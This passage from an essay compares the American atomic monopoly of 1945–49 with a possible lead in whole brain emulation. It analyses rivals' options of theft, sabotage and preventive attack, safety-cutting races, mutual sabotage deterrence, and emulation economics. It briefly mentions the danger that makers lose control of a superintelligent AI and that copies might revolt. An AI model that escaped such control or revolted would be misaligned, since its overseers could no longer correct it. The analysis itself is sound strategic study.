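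The order of the steps mattered because each side's plan would have left the other vulnerable during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, foreign inspectors would have visited Soviet mines and laboratories while the United States still had its bombs, and their reports could have given the Americans a list of targets. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its arsenal without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own, which it was.

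Accounts differ on whether better terms would have led to an agreement. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the original proposal, and quotes Oppenheimer calling Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". The Department of Energy's historians think the Soviets never meant to negotiate seriously. They cite a Soviet diplomat who privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The historians' view seems more likely, because Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, but Washington never tested it by offering a real concession.

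A leader in emulation that offered to share control would face the same suspicion. Its rivals would have to stop their own projects and admit inspectors while the leader still had working emulations, and they might reasonably think it was only trying to preserve its lead. An international authority for emulation would be easier to agree on before anyone had emulated a brain.

### How the monopoly ended

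While Baruch was negotiating with the Soviet Union, Congress restricted what the United States could share with Britain. British scientists had worked on the bomb during the war, and Roosevelt and Churchill had secretly agreed that the two countries would keep cooperating after it. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, put the programme under a civilian commission and restricted all information about making atomic weapons or their materials unless it had been declassified. American, British and Canadian officials still met in November 1947 to discuss what to declassify, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but British engineers no longer got help with designs.

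British ministers decided in January 1947 to build their own bomb, and Britain tested it in October 1952. They might have wanted one in any case, but the McMahon Act gave them another reason. Senator McMahon, who wrote the Act, did not know about the wartime agreement. If an alliance achieved emulation first, its junior members could find that the leading government's promises did not bind its legislature. They would also know enough to be dangerous competitors.

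The Act came too late to protect the most useful secrets. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, gave a Soviet courier a sketch of the plutonium bomb with its main dimensions. Ted Hall, a nineteen-year-old American physicist at the laboratory, separately passed on much of the same information. The overlap reassured Soviet intelligence officers, who had worried that the Americans might be feeding them false designs. Both men had learned so much because the laboratory held weekly meetings on every part of the project to speed up the work.

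Hall spied because he thought an American monopoly would be dangerous. He still defended his decision in 1997, although he admitted that he had been wrong about the nature of the Soviet state. *Espionage During the Manhattan Project* reports a general belief that the spies saved the Soviet Union three to five years. The historian David Holloway estimated one or two. Without the spies, the monopoly might have lasted until 1950 or 1951 by Holloway's estimate, or until sometime between 1952 and 1954 by the higher one.

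The people who built the bomb predicted the end of the monopoly better than the people watching the Soviet Union. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, expected a lead of no more than three or four years, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In July 1949, less than two months before the Soviet test, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War* notes that the test came far sooner than Washington had thought possible. A leader in emulation could also overestimate its lead if it judged that lead by how little it had heard about its rivals' work.

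### Why a leader might hold back

Bostrom suggests several reasons why a human organisation might not use a decisive strategic advantage to take over the world. According to Grace's summary of his chapter, he expects a superintelligence to be less inhibited. A leader staffed by emulations would fall between the two, since its workers would have human motives but the leader could choose and copy them.

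One reason is that people usually value a second fortune less than the first. Bostrom remarks that a state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of having ten times as much. Suppose, for example, that a government controls 1 unit of territory and its satisfaction equals the square root of the territory it controls. If it keeps what it has, its satisfaction is 1. If it bets everything on a probability p of getting 10 units, its expected satisfaction is p√10, or about 3.16p, so it should accept the bet only if p is above about 32 percent.

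Emulated advisers might share the government's caution and still make war more likely. If thousands of them designed weapons and planned campaigns until the chance of success rose from 10 to 40 percent, the government would now go to war even though its preferences had not changed. A more cautious government would demand better odds. One member of the reading group doubted that the United States would have accepted even a 50 percent chance of dominating the world if the alternative was its own destruction.

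Leaders may also refuse to do certain things whatever the odds, or stop when they have enough. Truman told his advisers in July 1948 that the atomic bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. A leader with such scruples would still have them after gaining control of emulation. An emulation of a decent official would also keep that official's scruples, at least at first, but a leader who wanted to avoid objections could scan someone else.

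Uncertainty also encourages restraint. Bostrom observes that even successful revolutions often fail to produce what their instigators promised, which makes people wary of irreversible and unprecedented acts. Thousands of emulated analysts could work through far more plans than Truman's staff, but other countries would still hide many important facts. The CIA was wrong about the Soviet bomb mainly because it lacked information. If all the analysts were copies of one person, they would also tend to agree, and a leader might wrongly treat their agreement as evidence that they were right.

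Bostrom uses an example to explain why divided institutions show restraint. If sixty people in a group of a hundred can seize power and exclude the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can later exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five can exclude the other fifteen. Everyone therefore has some reason to leave the existing rules alone. The American government of the 1940s was divided in a more ordinary way. The military wrote the war plans, but the civilian commission had custody of the bombs, and Truman refused to hand them over to the military during the Berlin crisis. Emulated staff would weaken this kind of restraint more than any other, because the leader could fill rival offices with copies of one loyal person. But a leader who needed a legislature's money or permission would still have to persuade it.

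The last reason concerns the harm done by conquest. Bostrom calls the human, moral and economic harm of conquering the world by nuclear war almost unthinkably large, even if the conqueror's enemies had no bombs. He thinks the harm would be far smaller if the conqueror were so advanced that it could disarm everyone else without hurting anybody. Shulman and Armstrong similarly argue that, with artificial intelligence, a leader whose research sped up enough could keep its monopoly with much less money and far fewer deaths than the United States could have. Emulation might eventually make this possible too, but at first the leader would face rivals who already had nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even a great technological lead would not make it safe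 to invade such rivals.

One government's restraint is also a very small sample. Suppose someone starts out treating every rate of restraint among sole possessors of a powerful technology as equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, seeing one of them hold back should raise the expected chance that the next one will from a half to two thirds. Even that is too high, because the United States had limited means and had just fought a world war, which gave it reasons to hold back that another possessor might not have. We also don't know whether Stalin would have held back if he had been the sole possessor for those four years.

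### Comparing the two technologies

The table compares the bomb in the years of the American monopoly with a working emulation that can earn its keep.

| Feature | Atomic bomb, 1945–49 | Whole brain emulation | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Destruction, or the threat of it | Most kinds of mental work | No |
| Gains from early use | None in peacetime | Income and output from the first useful job | No |
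| Effect on further research | Small | Could be large, since emulations can do research | No |
| Visibility | Tests leave radioactive debris | Runs inside ordinary-looking data centres | Only for the preparations |
| Scarce inputs | Uranium, plutonium and large plants | Scanning equipment at first, then chips and electricity | Partly |
| Copying after theft | Slow, because the thief must make the material | Fast, if the thief has enough computers | No |
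| Dependence on willing people | Tens of thousands of workers | Few humans, but many emulated people | Partly |
| Private ownership | Forbidden by law | Possible until a government steps in | Only after a state takes over |

The most important difference is in how the two advantages can be used. A bomb in storage earns nothing, so the United States could exploit its monopoly only by deciding to threaten or attack someone. Bostrom's reasons for restraint all concern that kind of decision. A leader in emulation could grow more powerful just by selling engineering or running its factories better, and it might come to dominate other countries without anyone having proposed it. Risk aversion would do little to prevent this, because each step would be profitable and fairly safe.

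American economic policy after the war may therefore be a better guide than American nuclear policy. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026) describes how the United States came through the war relatively unscathed, while Europe was in ruins and Britain was close to a financial crisis. In June 1947 the United States offered to help rebuild the European economy, in what became the Marshall Plan. The Soviet Union refused to take part, and the aid helped bind Western Europe to the United States. So American leaders were much more willing to use their economic strength than their bombs. A leader in emulation would have a similar kind of economic strength, and might use it as generously or much less so.

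The bomb also did little to speed up research, though it helped with the later invention of the fusion bomb, which uses a fission bomb to set it off. Norris notes that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American advance in nuclear weapons. Unlike bombs, emulated scientists could work on the next generation of emulations, so the American failure to stay ahead is only weak evidence that a leader in emulation would fail too.

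The United States found out quickly that its monopoly was over. On 3 September 1949 an American aircraft flying east of the Kamchatka peninsula collected radioactive particles on its filters. A laboratory in California measured how far several kinds of radioactive atom had decayed, found that they had all formed at the same time, and correctly dated the explosion to 29 August. Emulation leaves no such debris, so a leader might go on believing it was alone for months after a rival had started running copies, and base its plans on a monopoly that no longer existed. Preparations are more comparable, because scanning whole brains takes a lot of specialised equipment, as bomb-making does. But that equipment can go undetected, and American intelligence had missed much of the Soviet effort.

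Control of scarce materials looked promising in 1946. Geologists knew of only a few mines with ore good enough for weapons, including Shinkolobwe in the Belgian Congo, whose ore was typically 65 percent uranium. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Summerscales quotes, points out that no amount of knowledge could produce a bomb without uranium. But by the 1950s prospectors had found that uranium was much more common than anyone had thought, and owning all the mines was no longer realistic. A leader that relied on its rivals' lack of chips or microscopes could be disappointed in the same way, since both are manufactured and high prices would encourage others to make them.

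Theft would be a much greater danger to a leader in emulation than it was to the United States, because the thief would not need to make plutonium. The Soviet Union tested its bomb more than four years after Klaus Fuchs handed over a sketch of the American one. The American monopoly is therefore a poor guide to how long a leader in emulation would keep its lead after the first successful theft. It is a good guide to how such a theft might happen, because the spies were trusted insiders and the laboratory had given them wide access because it was in a hurry.

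The bomb also depended on a large number of willing people. About 55,000 worked in the American weapons complex in 1947, and over 142,000 in 1952. Truman had to appeal to the patriotism of AT&T's president to persuade the telephone company to manage one of the laboratories. A leader in emulation could replace most such workers with copies, so it would have fewer humans to recruit or persuade. But Hall's case might recur, because an emulated engineer could also conclude that her employer's monopoly was dangerous, and her copies might agree.

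Finally, the American government owned the bomb from the start. The Atomic Energy Act kept the weapons, the nuclear material and the plants that made it under government ownership, although private contractors ran much of the complex. A company might produce the first working emulation, and it could sell services or seek investors before any government understood what it had. If a state then took over the project, the disputes of the 1940s about secrecy, allies and civilian control would become relevant. But because no company ever owned an atomic bomb, those disputes do little to help predict what the company would do before a takeover.

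## How would rivals respond, and could a lead cause a war?

The Soviet Union responded to the American monopoly by spying on the bomb project and building its own bomb. A country that learned of another's lead in emulation could do the same. It could also sabotage the leader's project, attack it openly, bargain for a share, or accept the lead. Very little research on these choices concerns emulation. The nearest developed analysis is in a recent debate about whether a lead in advanced AI would cause a war. That debate is mainly about war between the United States and China.

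### What a rival could do

Catching up takes scanning equipment, chips and skilled people, and makes sense if the follower expects to succeed before the leader can shut it out. Some followers may even prefer to come second. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps and colleagues' volume on the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), suggests that China might let American companies get there first and then exploit their work, expecting to make better use of the technology. This plan would suit emulation well if scanning kept getting cheaper.

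Almost any rival would try to steal a copy of the emulation, because doing so could erase most of the leader's advantage. Thieves would need an insider or a way into the leader's computers, and they might take computing time as well as files. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation is more likely to destabilise world politics if processing time is easy to steal.

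Good security could make an attack more likely. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a dilemma for a country racing to build superintelligent AI. If foreign spies can get in, rivals can keep up by stealing the country's work, but if they can't, rivals have more reason to attack. The dilemma would be harder for a leader in emulation, because theft would be such an attractive alternative to war.

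Sabotage is easier than theft, since a saboteur only has to spoil the work. Contaminated chemicals or a badly calibrated microscope could ruin a brain that technicians had already cut up and could not scan again. Early emulations would often fail anyway, so the staff might blame their own methods. Mueller points out that some attacks on AI projects would cost so little that a rival might try them even with a tiny chance of success. The victim might also never learn whom to punish.

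A rival could attack openly with missiles or destructive hacking. Mueller lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies and researchers among the possible targets in a race to AGI. An attack makes sense only if the rival expects the lead to become intolerable, thinks it can still stop the project, and can survive the leader's response.

Bargaining works if the rival has something the leader wants, such as raw materials or a large market, and if each side can trust the other's promises. Accepting the lead makes sense for a country that can protect what it values most without emulations. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States do something similar by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an enemy's new weapons, whatever course the race takes.

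### Why a rival might strike early

Suppose a rival rates the harm of domination by the leader at 100, and the expected harm from retaliation at 10. This year the leader has one scanning plant, and an attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping the project. Attacking is worthwhile if the rival thinks the leader is more than 20 percent likely to dominate it, because 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10. Next year the leader will have hidden copies in several places, and an attack will have only a 5 percent chance of working. Attacking will then not be worthwhile even if the rival is certain that the leader will dominate it.

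The rival therefore has to decide whether to attack while it knows little about the leader's progress or intentions. Waiting for better evidence amounts to deciding not to attack. The same fear of losing the chance to attack motivated calls for preventive war in the 1940s. It also led the United States to consider crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

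A leader in emulation and a rival country would usually do better to make a deal than to fight. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a bargaining model in which two common causes of war are poor information and an inability to make binding promises. He applies it to a conflict between AI and humanity, but both problems could also arise between an emulation leader and its rival. Outsiders would struggle to measure the leader's strength, since much of it would depend on software.

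A rival would have trouble relying on the leader's promises because the leader would keep getting stronger. Suppose the two countries dispute a territory worth 100. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning and loses 10 whatever the outcome, so war is worth 40 to each. The leader offers the rival 45 percent of the territory, which both prefer to war. But once the leader has grown stronger, the rival's chance of winning will fall to 10 percent and war will be worth nothing to it. The leader could then take the territory back, and a rival that expects this may prefer to fight now. The leader might avoid the problem by immediately handing over something it can't take back, such as a working emulation.

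Mistaken beliefs could also start a war. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt states to attack in a race to AGI. In the newsletter Import AI's summary, the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. The newsletter added that telling governments how powerful the technology could become may itself be dangerous. A company that exaggerated its progress towards human emulation, as Eon Systems did with its fly, might therefore raise the risk of war as well as mislead its investors.

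Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to powerful AI in which the players who were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence because players risk nothing by starting a simulated war.

### A race to cut corners

A close race could cause a disaster even if nobody attacked. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competitors trade safety for speed. The paper is about AI, but its model applies to any technology race in which coming first brings a large advantage.

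Each team has an ability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, and then either succeeds, with probability s, or causes a disaster, with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

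Suppose two teams know each other's ability. The lead here is the difference in ability between them, not a length of time. If the follower lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where s is the leader's safety. To overtake, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − lead, which is then also its expected payoff. Overtaking is worthwhile if

s − lead > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > lead/e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the follower a reason to overtake, so it chooses

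s = lead/e

or complete safety if the lead is at least as large as e.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 if e is 0.5, which gives a 60 percent chance of disaster. If e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If e were 0.2 or less, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for the average risk when nobody can predict the teams' abilities. The table gives the results for teams with an enmity of 1 and abilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

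| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

In this example, adding competitors makes the race more dangerous. When there are only two teams, knowing more about their abilities also increases the danger. Two teams that know nothing about their abilities have little reason to cut corners on safety, because differences in ability will probably decide the race anyway. If they discover that they are almost level, a small cut in safety could decide it. Halving hostility (e) from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk for two fully informed teams from 42 to 23 percent.

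Sarah Kreps, writing in the same volume as Mueller, thinks instead that the main danger of the AGI race is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's progress and miscalculate. Both arguments can be right, because openness may make rivals in a close race more reckless, while secrecy may lead a state to attack a project that was years from success.

### How well does the model fit emulation?

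A disaster in the model harms every team. A bad scan wouldn't count as one because, although it might be terrible for the person it produced, it wouldn't harm the leader's rivals. A revolt by copies would count if the leader had put them in charge of weapons before testing them properly. The spread of edited workers who were highly productive but no longer cared about other people might also count.

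The model fits poorly before anyone has made a working emulation. An emulation must be accurate to work at all, so a team that skips checks on its scans may end up with nothing worse than a useless copy. At that stage, skill would probably matter much more than willingness to take risks, which in the model lowers the chance of disaster. The trade-off between speed and safety is more realistic afterwards, when a leader has to decide how quickly to copy its emulations, edit them and give them important jobs.

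The model also assumes that the race ends when one party succeeds, but a follower could keep going after losing, steal the leader's copy or bomb its computers. The percentages therefore help show how the risk changes, but they are not forecasts for emulation. History does support the assumption that competing states accept dangers to themselves and everyone else. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, and that false warnings of nuclear attack brought the superpowers close to war.

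A larger lead makes the winner safer in this model, since it can take more precautions. But a rival that expects to lose badly has more reason to attack. A leader trying to reduce the total danger would therefore need to stay ahead and also make its rivals less afraid of losing. In the model, that means lowering e, for example by sharing discoveries or merging projects.

### Deterrence by sabotage

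Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states can stop each other from dominating the world through AI by threatening to wreck each other's projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that feared a rival's project would begin by spying on it. It might then secretly corrupt data or make chips fail more often, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and finally launch missiles. If every government expected this response, none would try to dominate. They believe the leading AI powers are already in this position.

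Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a leader could protect itself by building underground. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and could cost several hundred billion dollars. It would be hard to cool and expand, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree not to fortify such sites. They would also put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and allow inspections so that rivals could tell threatening projects from ordinary services.

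*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

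Some of these objections are weaker for emulation before the first success. A project that relied on a few large scanning plants would have far fewer targets than a national AI industry, and losing one plant could set the project back for years. Intelligence would still be a problem, because a rival might know how many microscopes a plant contained but not whether the researchers had learned to turn their scans into working minds.

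Once the leader had a finished emulation, destroying its scanning plants would achieve much less. It could hide copies of the file in several places, and no inspector could prove that there were no hidden copies. Its computers would still be vulnerable, but it might rent or commandeer others. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of the leader's computing power, the leader would need about 3.3 doublings to recover. That would take about five years if its computing power doubled every 18 months, but little more than three months if it doubled every month. So although fast growth would give a rival more reason to attack, the rival would have less time to catch up afterwards.

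The most obvious time for a rival to attack would be when the leader first had a working emulation, but the leader might already have made backups by the time the rival learned of it. Threats of sabotage could therefore slow a project down, but would probably not restrain the leader for long after it had succeeded.

### Is racing self-defeating?

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions behind the case for an American race to superintelligence: that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. They argue that both assumptions make racing more dangerous. Rivals that understood what they stood to lose might attack first. An AI capable of defeating any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the rapid progress required for such an advantage would leave them little time to learn how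 to control it. If they did keep control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

In their view, a country could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not understand the technology's importance, could not discover how close it was to success, or thought they had a good chance of winning the race. The first condition removes the reason for racing, and the second is unlikely because the project would be so large. The third requires the race to be so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

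The argument about war carries over to emulation if governments expect the leader to gain a decisive advantage. The argument about democracy also carries over, since a leader could fill its army and police with loyal copies. The argument about losing control carries over less well, because an emulation's motives would be more familiar than an AI's, at least until someone edited it. All three arguments are weaker if emulation improves gradually, because rivals would have more time to catch up.

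Katzke and Futerman think each country would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so a country should hold back if q is greater than 1/9.

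This encouraging result depends on the low value assigned to winning alone. If that value were 9, a country would hold back only if it thought its rival was more than 50 percent likely to hold back too. If it were more than 10, the country would race whatever it expected its rival to do. A government might value winning alone more highly with emulation than with AI, because it would be less afraid of losing control of copies of someone it trusted. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation.

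Mutual restraint requires each side to check on the other without learning all its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would report only whether a site was following the rules. In 2010, Shulman proposed a similar role for emulations. Each country would choose someone it trusted and contribute emulated copies of that person to a joint inspection team. The team would run inside a program whose code every member could examine. The inspectors could send only short public messages, in which secrets would be hard to hide. The countries would also regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that they forgot what they had seen.

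A team like this might make a bargain between two countries with emulations much easier to enforce. It would be less useful to a country without emulations, which would have to rely on human inspectors or trust the leading country to scan one of its officials.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect the follower?

Fearon has doubts about invading a nuclear power because it would be hard to disarm one, even with AGI. The attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons before they could be used, or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores, and hit them at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation against a real enemy.

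A perfect defence against retaliation would be no easier, because the country under attack could add decoys, use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country beforehand. Greater economic strength would not overcome nuclear deterrence either. Fearon points out that North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

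Most of this argument also applies to emulation, because it depends on physical obstacles and missing information, which more engineers can't overcome just by thinking. It gives a nuclear-armed follower good reason to accept a rival's lead rather than start a war. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would lack this protection. Nuclear weapons also protect territory better than influence, so a follower might remain safe from invasion but still lose most of its export markets to the leader.

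In warning about war, Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence, which Fearon thinks unlikely. If he is right, a nuclear power has much less reason to attack a rival that takes the lead. But Mueller emphasises that governments act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless might still attack, and emulated scientists working in secret could make that mistake more likely.

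### Attackers who can be replaced

Nuclear deterrence also depends on the attacker fearing retaliation. In a 2010 paper, Shulman considers what would happen if the attacker's population were a superorganism. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other completely by striking first, though the victim's retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants.

Attacking would give each inhabitant a 90 percent chance of death, so inhabitants who care mainly about their own survival have a very strong reason not to do it. Members of a superorganism might be more willing to attack, because as long as the saved files survived, the attacker could run new copies once it had built enough hardware. Shulman argues that the group would regard the losses as no worse than the deletions of an ordinary day.

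But copying files would not replace the chips, power stations and factories that the war had destroyed. If the attacker lost 90 percent of its hardware along with its inhabitants, it would need 3.3 doubling times to return to its former size, even if it grew as fast as before. Shulman expects it to rebuild with the spoils of war, but if it had completely destroyed its enemy, there might be few working computers left to capture. The copies would also lose whatever they had learned since their last backups. A third country that had been a fifth of the attacker's size would now be twice as large, and could strike while the attacker was weak.

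The example is also unlikely to describe the first leader soon after its success. Its territory would still contain millions of humans who could not be restored from a file. Its rulers would probably be human and have the usual reasons to avoid a nuclear war. The danger would grow if emulations later came to make up most of the population and run the government.

Such a government's indifference to death could benefit it even if it never fought. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the outcome depends on which side will run the greater risk of nuclear war. A superorganism with secure backups could accept a very high risk, and an opponent that believed this might give way. A superorganism with a growing lead would have little reason to risk its hardware, since it could become dominant by waiting. One that was falling behind would be more dangerous, because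 it might see war as its last chance to avoid defeat and would fear the casualties less.

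## Would the leader sell emulation, hide it or share it, and who would get access?

How much rivals fear a leader will depend partly on what it does with its emulations. It could use them in secret for its own research, rent out their labour, scan members of the public for a fee, license the method to other firms, or give the method away. No firm has faced this choice, so the arguments for each option draw on how businesses handle other valuable secrets.

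### Five things to do with a working emulation

Secret research brings in no money directly, but it reveals the least. Suppose again that the hardware for one mind costs $10 an hour and an emulated engineer's work is worth $100. A leader that uses 1,000 such engineers around the clock on its own projects gives up about $790 million a year in profit from renting them out. That may still be a good investment. If the engineers find a way to halve the hardware that a mind needs, the leader can run 2,000 of them on the same machines. It could also sell the chips and programs they design without revealing who designed them. Rivals would have few clues beyond its purchases of chips and electricity, and perhaps an unusually large number of patents for a small staff. A government could continue this for years, but a startup would eventually need revenue.

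By renting out the emulations' labour, the leader earns the $90 difference on every hour and keeps most of its lead, because the emulations never leave its computers. A few dozen emulations could pass as people who work from home, but thousands probably could not, and rivals would then know that human emulation works, though not how to do it. The main danger is that an emulated engineer who knows a lot about the project would talk to strangers every day.

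The leader could charge the public very high prices for scans, especially people who are about to die. Whether these sales would erode its lead depends on who keeps the files. If customers take home their files and the software to run them, a rival only has to buy one scan to get both. A careful leader would therefore run its customers on its own machines and charge them rent for as long as they lived. Many people would hesitate to accept those terms. In io9's interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson warned that thieves could torture a stolen copy for secrets or make it compete with the original. A company that held the file could do the same.

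Licensing lets the leader collect royalties from emulations on other firms' computers as well as income from its own, but every licensee learns how to run emulations without the leader. Patents help only where courts will enforce them, and the leader must publish how the invention works to get one. Licensing therefore makes most sense among allies, or for a leader that expects a follower to achieve emulation within months anyway.

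If the leader gave the method away, its lead would end as soon as others could find scanning equipment and computers. If it owned data centres, it could still earn more from them as other firms bid for computing power, at least until there were so many copies that their work became cheap. Hanson expects some emulated people to offer themselves as "open source" workers whom anyone may copy. If one of them got out of the leader's computers, along with the software to run her, the leader could lose its monopoly.

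A company would probably keep its method secret at first, rent out emulated labour when it needed money, and license the method when a competitor was close to catching up. Licensing would be hard to reverse, because licensees would already know how emulation works.

### Hanson's contract lawyer

The price the leader can charge depends on how many copies are for hire. In 1994 Hanson worked out what would happen to wages if nobody controlled that number. He imagined an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether there are more people like her. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy will start with none of these. The lawyer agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, so the copy's wages must cover the least she would be willing to live on. If wages are well above that level, she will agree even if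 the copy starts out in debt for the hardware she runs on.

Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down, and the lawyer stops making copies only when the wage reaches her minimum. Lawyers who want more than that, human or emulated, lose their jobs, even though there are more lawyers in total. The argument requires only a few emulations to think like her, as long as they can't conspire to keep wages high. The lineage willing to work for the lowest wage could then fill a large part of the profession.

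Hanson's later description of the wage to io9 amounts to a formula:

w = h + T/n + c

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware, T is the cost of training an emulation for the job, n is the number of trained copies, and c is the extra cost of getting two productive emulations to compete for the job. The middle term favours large lineages. If training a lawyer costs $1 million, it adds $100,000 to the cost of each copy in a lineage of ten but only $10 in a lineage of 100,000. An equally talented newcomer would struggle to match the larger lineage's price.

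Talented workers would also stop earning much more than others, because copies of the best worker would be as plentiful as copies of any other. In a passage from *The Age of Em* that Econlib quotes, Hanson suggests that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, because lawyers would no longer cost so much more.

A lineage might try to stop its members from undercutting each other. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson described a contract under which the lineage pays for each copy's training and marketing and takes a share of her wages, so that she cannot agree to work for bare subsistence. A commenter objected that a copy who faces deletion has nothing to lose by breaking the contract, and that one defector could then make enough copies of herself to wipe out everyone's margin. Hanson replied that lineages without such contracts could not recover their training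 costs and would go bankrupt. That shows why lineages would want the contracts, but not how they would enforce them against a copy who could leave.

### What changes with a single owner

A sole leader could enforce the limit on copies much more easily, because a copy who wanted to undercut the others would need software that only the leader has. The leader would also have a strong reason to limit copies.

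Suppose 20,000 human lawyers earn $90 an hour, and each would keep practising for anything above $20 an hour. Clients hire 1,000 more lawyers for every $1 fall in the hourly rate. An emulated lawyer does the same work as a human and costs $10 an hour, which covers her hardware, her share of the training cost and the lowest wage she will accept. There are enough computers to run any number of copies.

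At a price of p dollars, clients want 1,000 × (110 − p) lawyers. If many owners compete, they keep adding copies until p falls to $10. A single owner leaves 20,000 of the places to humans and supplies the remaining 1,000 × (90 − p), making p − 10 on each. Its hourly profit is

1,000 × (90 − p)(p − 10)

which is highest when p is $50.

| | Before emulation | Many owners | One owner |
|---|---|---|---|
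| Emulated lawyers | 0 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Human lawyers still working | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| Price of an hour's work, and a human lawyer's wage | $90 | $10 | $50 |
| Cost of an emulated lawyer, including her pay | – | $10 | $10 |
| Owners' total profit per hour | – | $0 | $1.6 million |

Human lawyers are better off if the leader has a monopoly than if it faces competition, but their clients are worse off. The copies gain nothing from the monopoly, because they cost the owner $10 whether it charges clients $10 or $50. Some of them might have bargained for more before the leader scanned them, but afterwards they can't go to another employer.

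The human lawyers keep their jobs only because they will work for so little. If they refused to work for less than $40, the leader would do better to charge just under $40, supply the whole market with 70,000 copies, and earn about $2.1 million an hour. In the early months, a leader with hardware for 230 lawyers would lower the price by only 23 cents and would have no reason to hold any back. Deliberate limits would start to matter once the leader could run tens of thousands.

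High prices would also make theft more attractive. When many owners compete, a thief who runs a stolen copy of a lawyer earns no more than it costs to run her. When one owner charges $50 an hour, each stolen copy earns the thief about $40 an hour, or $350 million a year for 1,000 copies working nonstop. Hanson saw the same danger in minimum wages for emulations. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, another post on his blog, he argues that if an emulation costs $10 a year to create and $100 a year to hire, many people will be tempted to copy emulations against their will and run them on hidden computers. He cites Paul Krugman's account of Russian serfdom, in which landowners tied peasants to the land after land became plentiful and free labour became expensive. A leader worried about theft might therefore charge less than the price that maximises its immediate profit.

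### Who could be scanned

Being scanned, hiring emulated workers and owning a share of the profits are separate kinds of access, and a person could have one without the others.

At first almost nobody could pay for a scan. Even if the first scans cost $10 billion, which only a very rich sponsor could afford, the price would have to fall a hundred-thousandfold to reach $100,000. In the meantime, investors would pay to scan people whose copies they expected to be profitable. Hanson thought investors would look for capable people with extreme or pliable values, because such people would be the most likely to repay their loans. He also thought early technology probably couldn't scan a child and then model how the brain develops. Dementia would exclude many old people, since a scan can't recover what the disease has destroyed.

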